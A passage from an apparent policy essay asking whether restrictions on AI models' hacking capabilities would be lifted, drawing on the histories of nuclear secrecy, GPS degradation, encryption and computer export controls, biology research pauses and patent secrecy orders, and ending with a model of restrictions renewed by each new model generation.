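The end of the export controls shows that a government can lift a limit on AI models without an expiry date forcing it to. However, two cases are very little evidence of how often this will happen. Even if officials lifted such limits promptly only half the time, there would be a one in four chance that they lifted both of these promptly. The two cases also involved the same administration in the same few weeks, so they are weaker evidence than two independent cases would be.

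The concern behind the controls was unusually easy to resolve. Anthropic could retrain a filter in under three weeks and show officials the result. If a government restricted a model until hospitals had patched their old software, no company could meet that condition in three weeks.

Pressure to restore access was also strong. Anthropic's customers had lost a product they were already using, one of them had gone to court, and members of Congress had questioned the new use of export controls in a letter to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). People who have never had access to a model may complain less. GPT-5.6 is a partial counterexample, because the public had never had it and still got it after 13 days. However, OpenAI had already announced the model and promised a wider release within weeks.

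Some users may have been without access for more than 18 days. When Commerce withdrew the controls, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on restoring Mythos 5 access for the rest of its Glasswing partners, including those abroad. A foreign power company in Glasswing, for example, no longer needed an export license on June 30 but could still have been waiting for Mythos 5.

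## Nuclear secrecy after the Manhattan Project

The government lifted its limits on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models within three weeks, before any agency had built up staff and procedures to administer them. American nuclear secrecy shows what can happen when agencies have decades to build these up. It began as a wartime emergency measure. The scientists who wrote its first peacetime rules expected to relax it, and Congress tied part of it to a milestone. Officials have since released nearly all the basic science and civilian reactor technology, but after eighty years new information about nuclear weapons is still secret by default. The historian Alex Wellerstein traces this history in *Restricted Data* (2021).

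### The wartime secret and the Smyth Report

Physicists withheld nuclear research before any government asked them to. In February 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, began urging colleagues not to publish results on splitting uranium atoms, because he feared Nazi Germany would use them to build a bomb. By June 1940 a committee of American scientists was reviewing papers before publication and sending the sensitive ones to only a few researchers. It planned to publish them later with their original dates, so the authors would keep the credit.

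This temporary limit may have mattered a great deal. Quist recounts in *Security Classification of Information* that one withheld paper identified graphite as an excellent material for slowing neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements but got them wrong, so they turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. They might have found their mistake if they had read the American paper.

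The army took over the work in 1942 and treated everything in the Manhattan Project as secret. The bombing of Hiroshima then revealed that the bomb worked, which Leslie Groves, the general in charge, considered the biggest secret. He told Congress that his own scientists had not known this until they had spent almost $2 billion and about three years. Every other country could now start out knowing that a bomb could work.

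Within days of the bombing of Nagasaki, the War Department published a technical history of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. Officials thought that releasing some information would make it easier to protect the rest, according to *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, by the Energy Department's information office, OSTI. Quist reproduces the rules for what Smyth could include. A fact had to help readers understand the project or help scientists in their work. The other criteria were whether competent scientists already knew the fact or could deduce it, whether it had any real bearing on making bombs, and whether 15 scientists in a well-equipped college laboratory could discover it within a year.

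The 15-scientist test is an early rule based on how easily a rival could get the same knowledge, not on whether anyone has a defense. The equivalent test for an AI model would be whether a small laboratory could reproduce its hacking skills within a year.

People disagreed about how much the Smyth Report gave away. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, estimated that it would save a foreign government no more than three months. David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the postwar Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), called its release a serious breach of security. The designers of the first Soviet bomb read the report, as Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues (2023) note in *Roundtable Review 15-11*, a discussion of Wellerstein's book.

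### The Tolman Committee's three classes

After the war, scientists wanted to return to open research, and companies that had worked on the project wanted the army to declassify their reports. In November 1945 Groves asked Richard Tolman, one of his scientific advisers, to draft a policy. Tolman's committee included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the design of the bomb, and several other leaders of the project. They saw a case for close control of information if war was likely within five or ten years, but thought such control would "weaken us disastrously" in the longer run, perhaps twenty years on. They sorted the project's information into three classes.

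| Class | What it covered | When to release it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Basic science with little direct use in making or using bombs | Immediately |
| II | Science and technology that was valuable in peacetime but also useful for bombs | On a date that depended on how likely and how near war seemed |
| III | Mainly military information, such as the number of bombs | After a real reduction in the threat of atomic war |

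Classes II and III had conditions for release, but nobody could measure whether they had been met. An official who wanted to keep a Class II report secret could always argue that war was fairly likely. The conditions also concerned the threat of attack, whereas the milestones that people now propose for AI concern the state of defenses.

The committee listed three reasons against releasing information: doing so might endanger military security, weaken the American position in international talks, or endanger the government's patents. Only the first directly concerns the weapon's danger, so secrecy served several purposes from the beginning.

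President Truman approved the policy, and reviewers had declassified about 500 documents by the end of 1946. Many outside scientists dismissed this as insignificant. Even the project's senior reviewers were uneasy. That August, they wrote to Groves that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information", and that trying to keep them secret for even a year or two was bad for the country.

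### Restricted Data and the 1946 milestone

Congress was more cautious than the scientists. An early draft of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted technical information but left basic science free. Legislators found it hard to separate the two, and news of Soviet spying strengthened the case for tight control. The final Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the fissionable material they need, and using that material to generate power.

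Restricted Data is "born classified", meaning that information that fits the definition is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Other government information becomes secret when an official decides to classify it. A physicist could legally work out a bomb design at home, but could not legally show it to anyone who lacked the right clearance. The maximum penalty for passing on such information with intent to injure the United States was death.

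Restricted Data stayed secret unless the AEC's five commissioners determined that publishing it would not adversely affect "the common defense and security". Quist calls this a severe test, because almost any technical fact might help an adversary a little.

The Act does contain an early milestone clause. It barred the United States from exchanging information about industrial uses of atomic energy with other nations until Congress declared by joint resolution that "effective and enforceable international safeguards" against destructive uses existed. Congress evidently saw this ban as temporary, since the Act's opening section provided for such sharing "as soon as" safeguards could be devised. But the clause covered only industrial information and only foreign countries, so meeting its condition would not have ended the Restricted Data category.

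The clause usefully specifies who must certify the milestone, but it sets no standard for what counts as effective and no fallback date. It also made the outcome depend on the Soviet Union, because any worthwhile safeguards needed its agreement.

*Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, which Oppenheimer wrote with other government advisers in 1946, proposed a more gradual scheme, in which an international authority would take over dangerous nuclear work in stages. Agreeing on the timing of the stages would also have set a minimum rate at which the United States disclosed information. This would have replaced one distant milestone with a series of nearer ones. But the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on an authority, so no stages began.

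### After the Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. American officials still saw a purpose in secrecy, even though the country they most wanted to keep from having the bomb now had it. In February 1950 the AEC learned that Klaus Fuchs, a British physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, had been spying for Moscow, and exchanges with Britain fell sharply. In March the AEC asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine complied and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

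The United States still had secrets to protect after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949. No third country had the bomb yet, and the Soviet Union did not have a hydrogen bomb. Secrecy would have ended that year under a rule that considered only the most dangerous attacker, but not under one that waited until most potential attackers had a substitute.

In 1950, the AEC decided whether to release information by asking if it would help the American program more than a potential enemy's. This rule did not cover weapon secrets, basic science or industrial exchanges. The question is much like asking whether a limit on an AI model delays attackers more than defenders. The Soviet bomb test should have changed the answer for many facts, because releasing them would not help the Soviets if they already knew them.

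Progress abroad put pressure on the ban on exchanges. In 1951 the AEC's chairman, Gordon Dean, told the National Security Council that applying the Act had become "increasingly difficult" as other countries developed atomic energy. That October, in *Public Law 235* (1951), Congress allowed the AEC to share some information on reactors and fissionable material, but not on the design of weapons. Sharing required the commissioners' unanimous agreement, a written recommendation from the National Security Council, the president's written approval, and thirty days' notice to a congressional committee.

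In 1954 Congress replaced the Act and reworded the condition for sharing nuclear information with other nations. The version still in force, in the U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission*, bars exchanges of any Restricted Data with other nations until an "international arrangement" has established effective and enforceable safeguards, except for approved cooperation. The new wording does not require Congress to declare that the safeguards are effective, and it leaves unclear who should decide.

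There is no sign that Congress ever made the declaration that the 1946 Act called for. It allowed more exchanges by adding exceptions, and left the condition in the law. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects civilian nuclear sites in most countries, but North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and later tested a bomb, so it is doubtful that these safeguards are "enforceable," as the Act required. Officials don't have to decide whether the condition has been met, because the exceptions already allow the sharing that the government wants.

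### Reactors, fusion and Atoms for Peace

The largest early releases happened because the government's goals changed. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed his "Atoms for Peace" plan for sharing peaceful nuclear technology to the United Nations, and American companies hoped to build power reactors. The 1946 Act had treated help with reactors as help with weapons. The 1954 Act let the government help with reactors and rely on safeguards to keep the material out of bombs. Eisenhower said that American technicians could now help friendly nations build reactors.

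The new Act also lowered the bar for release. The AEC could declassify information if this posed no "undue risk", and it had to review Restricted Data continuously. Quist gives figures for several large reviews of documents:

| Review | Main reason | Documents reviewed | Declassified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1955–56 | Commercial atomic energy | 30,773 | 10,916 (35%) |
| 1957 | New rules that released most reactor technology | 18,677 | 9,076 (49%) |
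| 1971–78 | Controversy over the Pentagon Papers | About 2,782,000 | About 1,457,000 (52%) |

In 1958 the United States and Britain declassified all their research on controlled fusion, which they hoped would one day generate power, and announced this in Geneva around the time of a United Nations conference. (Quist dates the announcement to 1957, but the conference met in September 1958.) By 1960 nearly all the technology for isolating and handling plutonium was also public, so both reactor companies and countries that wanted plutonium for a bomb could use it.

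The AEC was stricter about gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. In the 1960s it asked four companies with permits for private centrifuge research to stop, and they did. Both technologies could help a country make a bomb, so danger alone doesn't explain the difference. The power industry's plans for plutonium probably explain at least part of it.

By the end of 1972, only the programs for weapons, for separating isotopes and for naval reactors were still secret to any significant extent. The Energy Department, which inherited the AEC's secrets in 1977, later estimated how much it and its predecessors had released:

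| Subject | Share declassified | By |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic science | 100% | 1953 |
| Civilian nuclear power | 100% | 1959 |
| Separation of uranium isotopes | About 50% | 1989 |
| Nuclear weapon technology | About 50% | 1993 |

The percentages must be rough, since knowledge has no natural unit, but the order is clear. Releasing the basic science took eight years from the end of the war, even though Tolman's committee had wanted to release much of it immediately.

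### The *Progressive* case and the mistaken releases

In 1979 the US government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The author, Howard Morland, was an activist with little training in physics. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021) explains that Morland worked out the design by interviewing weapons scientists and reading encyclopedia articles, including one by Edward Teller, who had helped invent the design.

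The government won a preliminary injunction but dropped the case after others published essentially the same information. According to Quist's 2002 history, the government had taken no other private party to court for refusing to keep Restricted Data secret. No court therefore gave a final ruling on whether the government can suppress a design that a citizen has pieced together from public sources.

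The case also exposed a drawback of enforcing secrecy in public. As Falcone points out in the roundtable, the government had to declare how accurate and dangerous Morland's information was to stop him. An AI company faces a milder version of this problem when it explains why a model is too dangerous to release, because rivals learn what is possible.

At about the same time, officials discovered that they had released real weapon designs by accident. The review of 1971–78 had moved fast. In early 1973 about 25 people at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory went through 388,092 documents in 33 days. If they all worked every day, each reviewed about 470 documents a day, or roughly one a minute. In 1978 a visitor to the laboratory's public library found a report with significant weapon design information. The same visitor found another a year later while looking for material relevant to the *Progressive*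 case.

Congress's auditors concluded that 6% of the documents declassified at Los Alamos in 1973 should have stayed secret. The Energy Department estimated an error rate of 1% to 3% for the whole declassification program, or roughly 15,000 to 44,000 documents. It responded by treating everything the program had declassified as secret again until someone could recheck it, so well over a million harmless documents lost their clearance for release. The recheck became part of a larger initiative only in 1993.

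### The Openness Initiative and the 25-year rule

In December 1993, two years after the Soviet Union broke up, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary began an Openness Initiative with what she called the largest declassification in the department's history. More releases followed in 1994, 1996 and 1997. The National Academy of Sciences advised in 1995 that anyone who wanted to keep information secret should have to justify it. In 1997 a group of about 50 reviewers recommended ending the born-classified principle, but Congress left it in place.

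The reviewers wrote that "Classification may delay, but cannot prevent, acquisition of a first-generation nuclear weapon". They still wanted stronger protection for 137 topics. They also held that a leak is not necessarily a reason to declassify something, and that designs the United States considers obsolete may be worth protecting from terrorists. Both principles are defensible, but together they remove two of the most obvious reasons to declassify information.

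In 1995, President Clinton issued an executive order that generally required agencies to declassify historically valuable records once they were 25 years old. The order did not apply to Restricted Data, because Congress created that category by law and a president cannot override a law by executive order. It also exempted Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name. This category covers information on the military use of nuclear weapons, such as where they are stored, that officers can see with ordinary military clearances.

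Agencies hurried to meet the order's deadline, and some declassified whole series of files after checking only a sample, missing nuclear information in some of the files. In October 1998 Congress required a page-by-page search of such records unless they were highly unlikely to contain nuclear information. When the Energy Department checked 948,000 pages that other agencies had already released, it found nuclear secrets on 14,890, or 1.6%. Later audits of about 184 million pages at the National Archives found 654 documents with such information, so the problem seems to have been concentrated in a small part of the files. But the search requirement slowed the release of old records, including many that had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

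The department also tightened its own practice. The last public edition of its list of declassified facts is dated January 2001, and by 2002 it was restricting newer editions to official use. In June 2001 the Energy Secretary classified privately developed information on enriching uranium with lasers. This was the first use of a 1998 rule that requires the Secretary to make such decisions personally.

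There is no good public estimate of how much remains secret. In an interview with D'Agostino (2021), Wellerstein said that officials had reviewed only a small fraction of classified records for release, so much of what is still secret may be harmless information that nobody has checked.

### Why so much is still secret

One explanation for why nuclear secrecy lasted is that institutions preserve themselves. Wellerstein, responding to reviewers in the roundtable, argues that organizations keep secrecy going and make it hard to undo. As each stated reason for nuclear secrecy expired, officials gave another: first beating Nazi Germany, then surprising Japan, then the arms race with the Soviet Union, and later keeping bombs from other countries and terrorists.

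The clearest evidence of self-protection is that in 1947 and 1948 AEC officials kept documents about radiation experiments on human beings secret because they feared embarrassment and lawsuits. Self-protection also explains the backlog of unreviewed records well. It explains less well why the AEC released all its civilian reactor technology within five years of the 1954 Act, since an agency concerned only with its own power would have been unlikely to do that. Hunt, another reviewer in the roundtable, accepts that the United States has declassified more than other nuclear powers.

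The other explanation is that the weapon stayed dangerous. No country has a defense that could stop a large missile attack, and a bomb built to a 1945 design would still destroy a city. This explains why officials eventually settled on keeping weapon designs, uranium enrichment and naval reactors secret, but not the radiation documents, the eight years it took to release all the basic science, or the early release of plutonium technology.

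It also assumes that secrecy keeps countries from getting the bomb, which Wellerstein doubts. He told D'Agostino that countries that fail usually do so because of things like politics, cost, treaties and sabotage, and seldom because they lack written information. He thinks the best argument for secrecy is that it might slow a country down and give diplomats more time. He finds this argument for a head start reasonable but hard to prove.

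Wellerstein's description of the reviewers' work fits the record better than either explanation alone. Releasing one technical fact might help a few physicists a little, but in the worst case it might help a hostile government build a bomb, and the release can't be undone. So a sensible reviewer waits a couple of years, and the next reviewer has the same reasons to wait. The rule for lifting AI limits gives the same result. It requires confidence of at least E/(E + L) that release is safe, where E is the harm from a mistaken release and L is the harm from another year's delay. If E is 999 times L, the reviewer must be 99.9% sure. A secret can therefore last even if nobody is paranoid or self-interested, though the total harm from thousands of such decisions may be large.

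This pattern usually broke under pressure from people outside the secrecy system who wanted the information or distrusted the secrecy. In the 1950s the pressure came from reactor companies and Eisenhower's diplomats, in 1971 from the controversy over the Pentagon Papers, and after the Cold War from a president who wanted more open government. The Soviet bomb weakened the case for secrecy but created no comparable demand for release. Anthropic's customers applied similar pressure during the export controls of June 2026.

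The two explanations also lead to different predictions about AI. If secrets are kept because they are dangerous, limits on AI models' hacking skills could end once operators have patched their software. The limits could continue after that if institutions are the main cause of secrecy.

The comparison with nuclear secrets is weakest when the information is itself the finished product. A country that learns how a bomb works still needs uranium or plutonium, and the factories to produce it. Wellerstein contrasts this with a computer virus, whose code is the working technology. Open weights are closer to the virus. When the Atomic Energy Commission published its reactor research, it still controlled fissionable material, but a developer that publishes weights has no such second control.

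## Whether other security restrictions were lifted

Nuclear secrecy may have lasted because nuclear weapons are so dangerous, which makes it a poor guide by itself to whether other restrictions last. Governments and scientists have also restricted satellite signals, encryption, fast computers, experiments on microbes, and patents. They lifted some of these restrictions and kept others.

### The degraded GPS signal

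The US military built the Global Positioning System (GPS) and feared that enemies would use it to aim weapons, so it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, a practice known as Selective Availability. From March 25, 1990, civilian receivers could be wrong by about 100 meters, according to *GPS SA Event Talking Points*, government notes for the announcement that ended the practice. The military turned Selective Availability off from September 1990 to July 1991 for the Gulf War, when many American soldiers carried civilian receivers. In that war, the restriction would evidently have hindered American forces more than it protected them.

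President Clinton's administration announced in *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996) that it intended to end the degradation within a decade, while giving the armed forces enough time and money to prepare to operate without it. From 2000, the president would also have to decide every year whether to continue it. Clinton ended the practice at the first annual review, in May 2000, six years ahead of the target date.

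His advisers gave several reasons in memos that have since been declassified (Clinton Presidential Library, 2026). The military had shown that it could block GPS signals in a single region, and enemy systems that used GPS for targeting had "not materialized as expected". Defense Secretary William Cohen judged that degrading the signal had minimal military value and that the economic and international benefits of better civilian GPS far outweighed it. The advisers also hoped to discourage Europe from building a rival system, Galileo, but Europe built it. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000), Clinton gave the public most of these reasons but did not mention Galileo.

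A government fact sheet, *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000), reported more than 4 million users and projected that the market would double within three years, from $8 billion to over $16 billion, so a lot of money was at stake. Users also had a way around the restriction. A ground station at a known position can measure the error in the signal and broadcast a correction. The US Coast Guard was already running such stations along the American coast, so one part of the government was correcting errors that another part had introduced.

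The GPS decision is probably the clearest case of a government lifting a security restriction after reaching a defensive milestone. Once the military could jam GPS around a battlefield, it no longer needed to degrade the signal worldwide. But the memos don't show whether the milestone would have been enough without the weak threat and the commercial benefits, and most of Cohen's assessment is still secret.

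The decision was also easy to reverse. Clinton ordered the Defense Department not to give up its ability to restore the degradation later, so officials needed less certainty than the reviewers of nuclear secrets did. The government did not decide to stop buying satellites with the feature until 2007, when it announced the change in the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary*.

### Encryption exports

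For decades the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a license to export it. Officials feared that foreign governments, criminals and terrorists would use it to hide their messages from American intelligence agencies. In the early 1990s, companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. A 56-bit key, then the standard for American banks, has 65,536 times as many, because each extra bit doubles the number.

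At the end of 1996, the government began to let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop a way for officials to recover the keys. The expiry date applied to the permission, not to the restriction. When the two years ended, the government kept the permission and dropped the demand for key recovery. In January 2000, it allowed companies to sell retail products with keys of any length to almost every country after a one-time review.

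Better hardware had made the old limits hard to defend. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. At that speed, finding a 40-bit key would have taken about three seconds. Foreign customers could also buy strong encryption elsewhere. A 1999 survey led by researchers at George Washington University found 805 encryption products made outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong algorithms.

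American software companies complained that they were losing these sales, and more than 250 members of the House cosponsored a bill to remove most of the controls. The government also faced pressure from a lawsuit by Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish the code of an encryption program. In May 1999 an appeals court in California ruled 2 to 1 that the controls violated his right to free speech. The court then withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing, without a final judgment requiring it to.

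The controls continued to weaken security after they ended. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys once designed for export, and that attackers could make some browsers use them.

### Thresholds for exporting computers

The United States restricted exports of fast computers to keep other countries from using them to design nuclear weapons or break codes. The government measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996, a civilian customer in a country such as China, India or Russia could buy a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS without an individual license. The government raised this threshold to 12,300 in 1999, to 20,000 and then 28,000 in 2000, to 85,000 in 2001 and to 190,000 in 2002.

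That is a 27-fold increase in six years, or a doubling about every 15 months. Ordinary hardware improved so fast that a threshold meant for supercomputers soon covered desktop machines. Apple advertised a 1999 desktop as the first personal computer that the US government classed as a weapon. Buyers could also build a large computer by connecting many small ones that needed no license.

For part of this period, Congress required the president to wait 180 days before a higher threshold took effect. If computer speeds doubled every 15 months, computers would have become about a third faster during the wait.

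The government could make these increases without showing that other countries had become less dangerous or that the United States was better defended. Congress's auditors criticized it for not properly assessing how the increases would affect national security. The increases resemble the automatically rising threshold that legislators could use for AI models, except that officials made each change themselves, under heavy pressure from computer makers. Officials could also tighten controls, as they did sharply in October 2022 for sales of advanced AI chips and supercomputer parts to China.

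### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In July 1974 a group of prominent biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They feared that a modified bacterium could escape from a laboratory and spread resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumor viruses. The pause was to last until scientists understood the hazards better or could adequately contain the organisms.

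About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that depended on the danger, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The moratorium had lasted about seven months, although many American researchers waited until the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines in June 1976.

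The NIH began to loosen its guidelines substantially in late 1978, after several years of experiments had caused no known harm and new evidence indicated that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to become dangerous. By the early 1980s, the guidelines exempted most experiments.

The scientists therefore roughly followed the condition they had set. It helped that the people under the restriction also understood the hazard and could build the protection. A milestone for patching software would instead mean waiting for thousands of hospitals to act. But the scientists were judging their own work, and critics at the time thought the public should have had more say.

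### The H5N1 pause of 2012

In 2011 two research teams, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Critics feared that the virus could escape by accident and that terrorists could copy the methods. That December an American advisory board recommended that journals publish the work without the details needed to repeat it. The board changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared by June.

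On January 20, 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in this kind of work to give governments and scientists time to discuss it. They ended the pause after 369 days, on January 23, 2013, writing that its aims had been met in some countries but that colleagues in places without settled rules, including the United States, should continue to wait.

Sixty days was far too short to organize international discussions and write new rules. The researchers had given both a date and a purpose, and when the date arrived before the purpose was met, they kept to the purpose.

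### Gain-of-function funding since 2014

In October 2014, shortly after federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples, the US government stopped new funding for research that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious, often called gain-of-function research. The pause was to last until the government had a new policy for judging such work, which took until December 2017. It initially halted 21 projects, but the NIH let 10 of them resume under exceptions before it ended. After the pause, proposals for the riskiest experiments had to pass a special review to get federal money.

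The next restriction, on gain-of-function research, had a similar condition but a different result. A stricter oversight policy from 2024 was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also led the NIH to terminate or suspend funding for research that the agency considered dangerous.

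The science office missed the September deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The office approved the new policy more than ten months late, on July 20, 2026 (ASPR, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*).

This time, the new policy did not let the work resume. It bans federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research and adds reviews and reporting for other life sciences research, according to the NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains that research is in the banned category if it makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist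 vaccines. Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) adds that the policy classifies research by its possible consequences instead of by a limited list of pathogens, so it may affect scientists whose organisms were not on the old list.

In both cases the government restricted research while it wrote a policy, then replaced the restriction with that policy. The result was renewed funding in 2017 and a ban in 2026. A condition like "until new rules are in place" therefore specifies when officials will decide, but not what would make the activity safe enough to allow.

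### Patent secrecy orders

The US government can withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. Congress first allowed this in 1917, for inventions that could help an enemy in wartime. After the Second World War, officials lifted 6,575 wartime orders, according to the encyclopedia article *Invention Secrecy Act*.

Congress extended the power to keep inventions secret into peacetime with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, a secrecy order lasts at most one year, but the patent commissioner must renew it whenever the agency that requested it determines that the national interest still requires secrecy. Orders made or in force during a declared national emergency last until six months after the emergency ends.

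Because of that exception, the one-year limit had no effect for decades. President Truman declared an emergency in December 1950, during the Korean War, and it did not formally end until 1978. Agencies could therefore leave orders in force without review until March 1979, as the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) recounts. When they had to review each order, they renewed 3,300. One application, filed in 1933, had been under an order since 1947.

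The committee also found that secrecy orders could remain in force after the reason for them had gone. In September 1970 the Air Force declassified a radar-absorbing tile, partly because technology had advanced. The order on the tile's patent application stayed in force until February 1975, although the manufacturer had told the Air Force that the material had commercial uses.

Publicity sometimes got an order lifted much faster. In April 1978 the computer scientist George Davida received a secrecy order for an encryption device, at the request of the National Security Agency. Newspapers across the country covered the story, and the government lifted the order in June. Few inventors get that much attention. The committee found that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate. Inventors can sue for compensation, and two received $63,000 in a 2015 settlement, according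 to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*.

At the end of fiscal 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force. Officials imposed 356 new orders that year and lifted 40, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces the Patent Office's figures. From 2020 to 2024, they imposed 674 and lifted 81. Even at the 2024 rate, lifting all 6,471 would take about 160 years.

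Of the 674 new orders, 76 were for private inventors with no government involvement. Many orders cover inventions by the government or its contractors, and some only restrict exports, so the totals can mislead readers about how often the government silences private inventors. The figures still show that a one-year limit achieves little when the agency that wants secrecy also decides on renewal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention secrecy 2017* notes that agencies renew most orders year after year.

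### What ended each restriction

| Restriction | Stated danger | End condition set in advance | Duration | What ended or eased it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Degraded civilian GPS | Enemies aiming weapons | From 1996: military readiness, with a target of 2006 and yearly reviews | 10 years, with a break for the Gulf War | Regional jamming, a weak threat and commercial benefits |
| Encryption exports | Enemies and criminals hiding messages | None for the controls as a whole | Decades, until the main easing in 2000 | Foreign products, industry lobbying and lawsuits |
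| Computer exports | Weapons design and codebreaking | None; officials revised the threshold | Still in force in changed form | Faster hardware and industry lobbying |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | Accidental release | Better knowledge of the hazard or adequate containment | 7 months | Agreement on containment |
| H5N1 pause | Accidents and misuse | 60 days, for discussion | 369 days | Researchers' judgment that discussions had achieved enough |
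| Gain-of-function funding pause, 2014 | Mainly accidents | A new policy | 3 years and 2 months | A new review process |
| Gain-of-function suspension, 2025 | Accidents and misuse | A new policy within 120 days | Still in force, as a funding ban since 2026 | Nothing |
| Patent secrecy | Enemies learning about inventions | One year, unless an agency renews | In peacetime since 1951 | Nothing for the system; agencies lift a few orders each year |

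Officials or scientists lifted or substantially eased six of these eight restrictions. New protections helped end the GPS degradation and the DNA moratorium. The H5N1 and 2014 pauses ended after scientists or officials finished discussions or rule-making. Foreign competition, better hardware and lobbying together account for most of the easing for encryption and computers. Their effects are hard to separate because companies lobbied hardest when foreign rivals could already sell the same products. No court ruling alone ended any of the eight restrictions.

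None of these restrictions ended because a date arrived, either. Clinton acted before his target date, the flu researchers passed theirs, the science office missed its deadline for a new policy, and agencies renew patent secrecy orders every year. The people who had set or wanted these restrictions could move the date themselves. Expiry dates can still work when an extension needs wider agreement. The federal ban on assault weapons expired on schedule because extending it required a vote of Congress.

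Tying the end of a restriction to a condition in the world worked somewhat better than tying it to a date. Officials and scientists broadly followed the conditions set for GPS and recombinant DNA. This is very weak evidence, because these were the only two cases in which somebody wrote down in advance what protection should exist before the restriction ended.

Most of these restrictions were only partly lifted. Laboratories had to follow guidelines after Asilomar, virus researchers had to pass new reviews, and encryption companies had to submit products for inspection. Only civilian GPS users had no new rule to follow. Anthropic's release of Fable 5 was also partial, since the model came with filters.

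### Why the sample may mislead

These eight restrictions are well known and mostly American, not a random sample. Many became well known because people fought them, and the fighting helped end several. Secret restrictions that nobody challenges rarely get into the history books, so the sample probably overstates how often restrictions are lifted. The sample may also be biased the other way, because people forget minor restrictions that ended quickly and without argument.

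The result also depends heavily on what counts as one case. Patent secrecy is a single row in the table, but it consists of thousands of separate orders, each with its own yearly renewal. If each order counted as a case, almost none of the restrictions in the sample would have been lifted in any recent year. Limits on AI models could likewise be single restrictions or systems of many separate decisions. A limit on one famous model, like the export controls of June 2026, draws attention from customers, lawyers and reporters. A standing system that restricts dozens of models and thousands of applicants could produce many decisions that nobody outside notices.

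The restrictions also had different purposes. Advocates of temporary AI limits are mainly concerned with attackers, whereas the DNA moratorium and much of the argument about altered viruses concerned accidents. The spread of a technology is a good reason to end many limits aimed at attackers, but a much weaker reason to end one meant to prevent accidents. If a hostile government already has a fast computer, refusing to sell it another may achieve little. But if ten foreign laboratories are already working with a dangerous virus, and each has a 0.1% chance of an escape every year, an eleventh still adds almost 0.1% to the yearly chance of an escape.

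Laboratories can also reduce accidents by improving their own precautions, whereas protection against attackers usually depends on many other people. The quick end of the DNA moratorium is therefore poor evidence about how soon a limit on AI models' hacking skills would end. The encryption controls are a misleading comparison because encryption mostly protects people from attack, and the controls preserved American agencies' ability to read foreign messages. An AI limit with the same purpose would not end when defenders were ready, because officials would be trying to prevent better defenses abroad.

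Of the restrictions covered here that were aimed mainly at hostile users, the GPS restriction is the only one that officials lifted partly because defenses had improved. The defender was a single organization, the US military, which could test its own jamming and tell the president it was ready. No comparable official can test the defenses of thousands of hospitals and water utilities and report that they are ready.

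## Whether each new model generation restarts the clock

The GPS signal that the US military learned to jam changed little, but AI models keep improving. By the time hospitals have protected themselves against one model, a better one may be able to get past their new defenses. The treadmill problem is the possibility that each model generation opens a new offense window before defenders have closed the last one. The public would then always be under some restriction, even if each one ended on schedule.

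### How much of the time restrictions would apply

Suppose a new model generation appears every G days, defenders need C days to prepare for what it can do, and access to it is restricted for exactly those C days. If C is less than G, restrictions are in force for a fraction C/G of the time. If C is equal to or greater than G, a restriction is always in force, because each new one begins by the time the previous one ends.

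Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. On September 1, OpenAI said that only a small group of testers would get its Astra model's most advanced hacking abilities (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). The 147 days between these announcements give an estimate of G.

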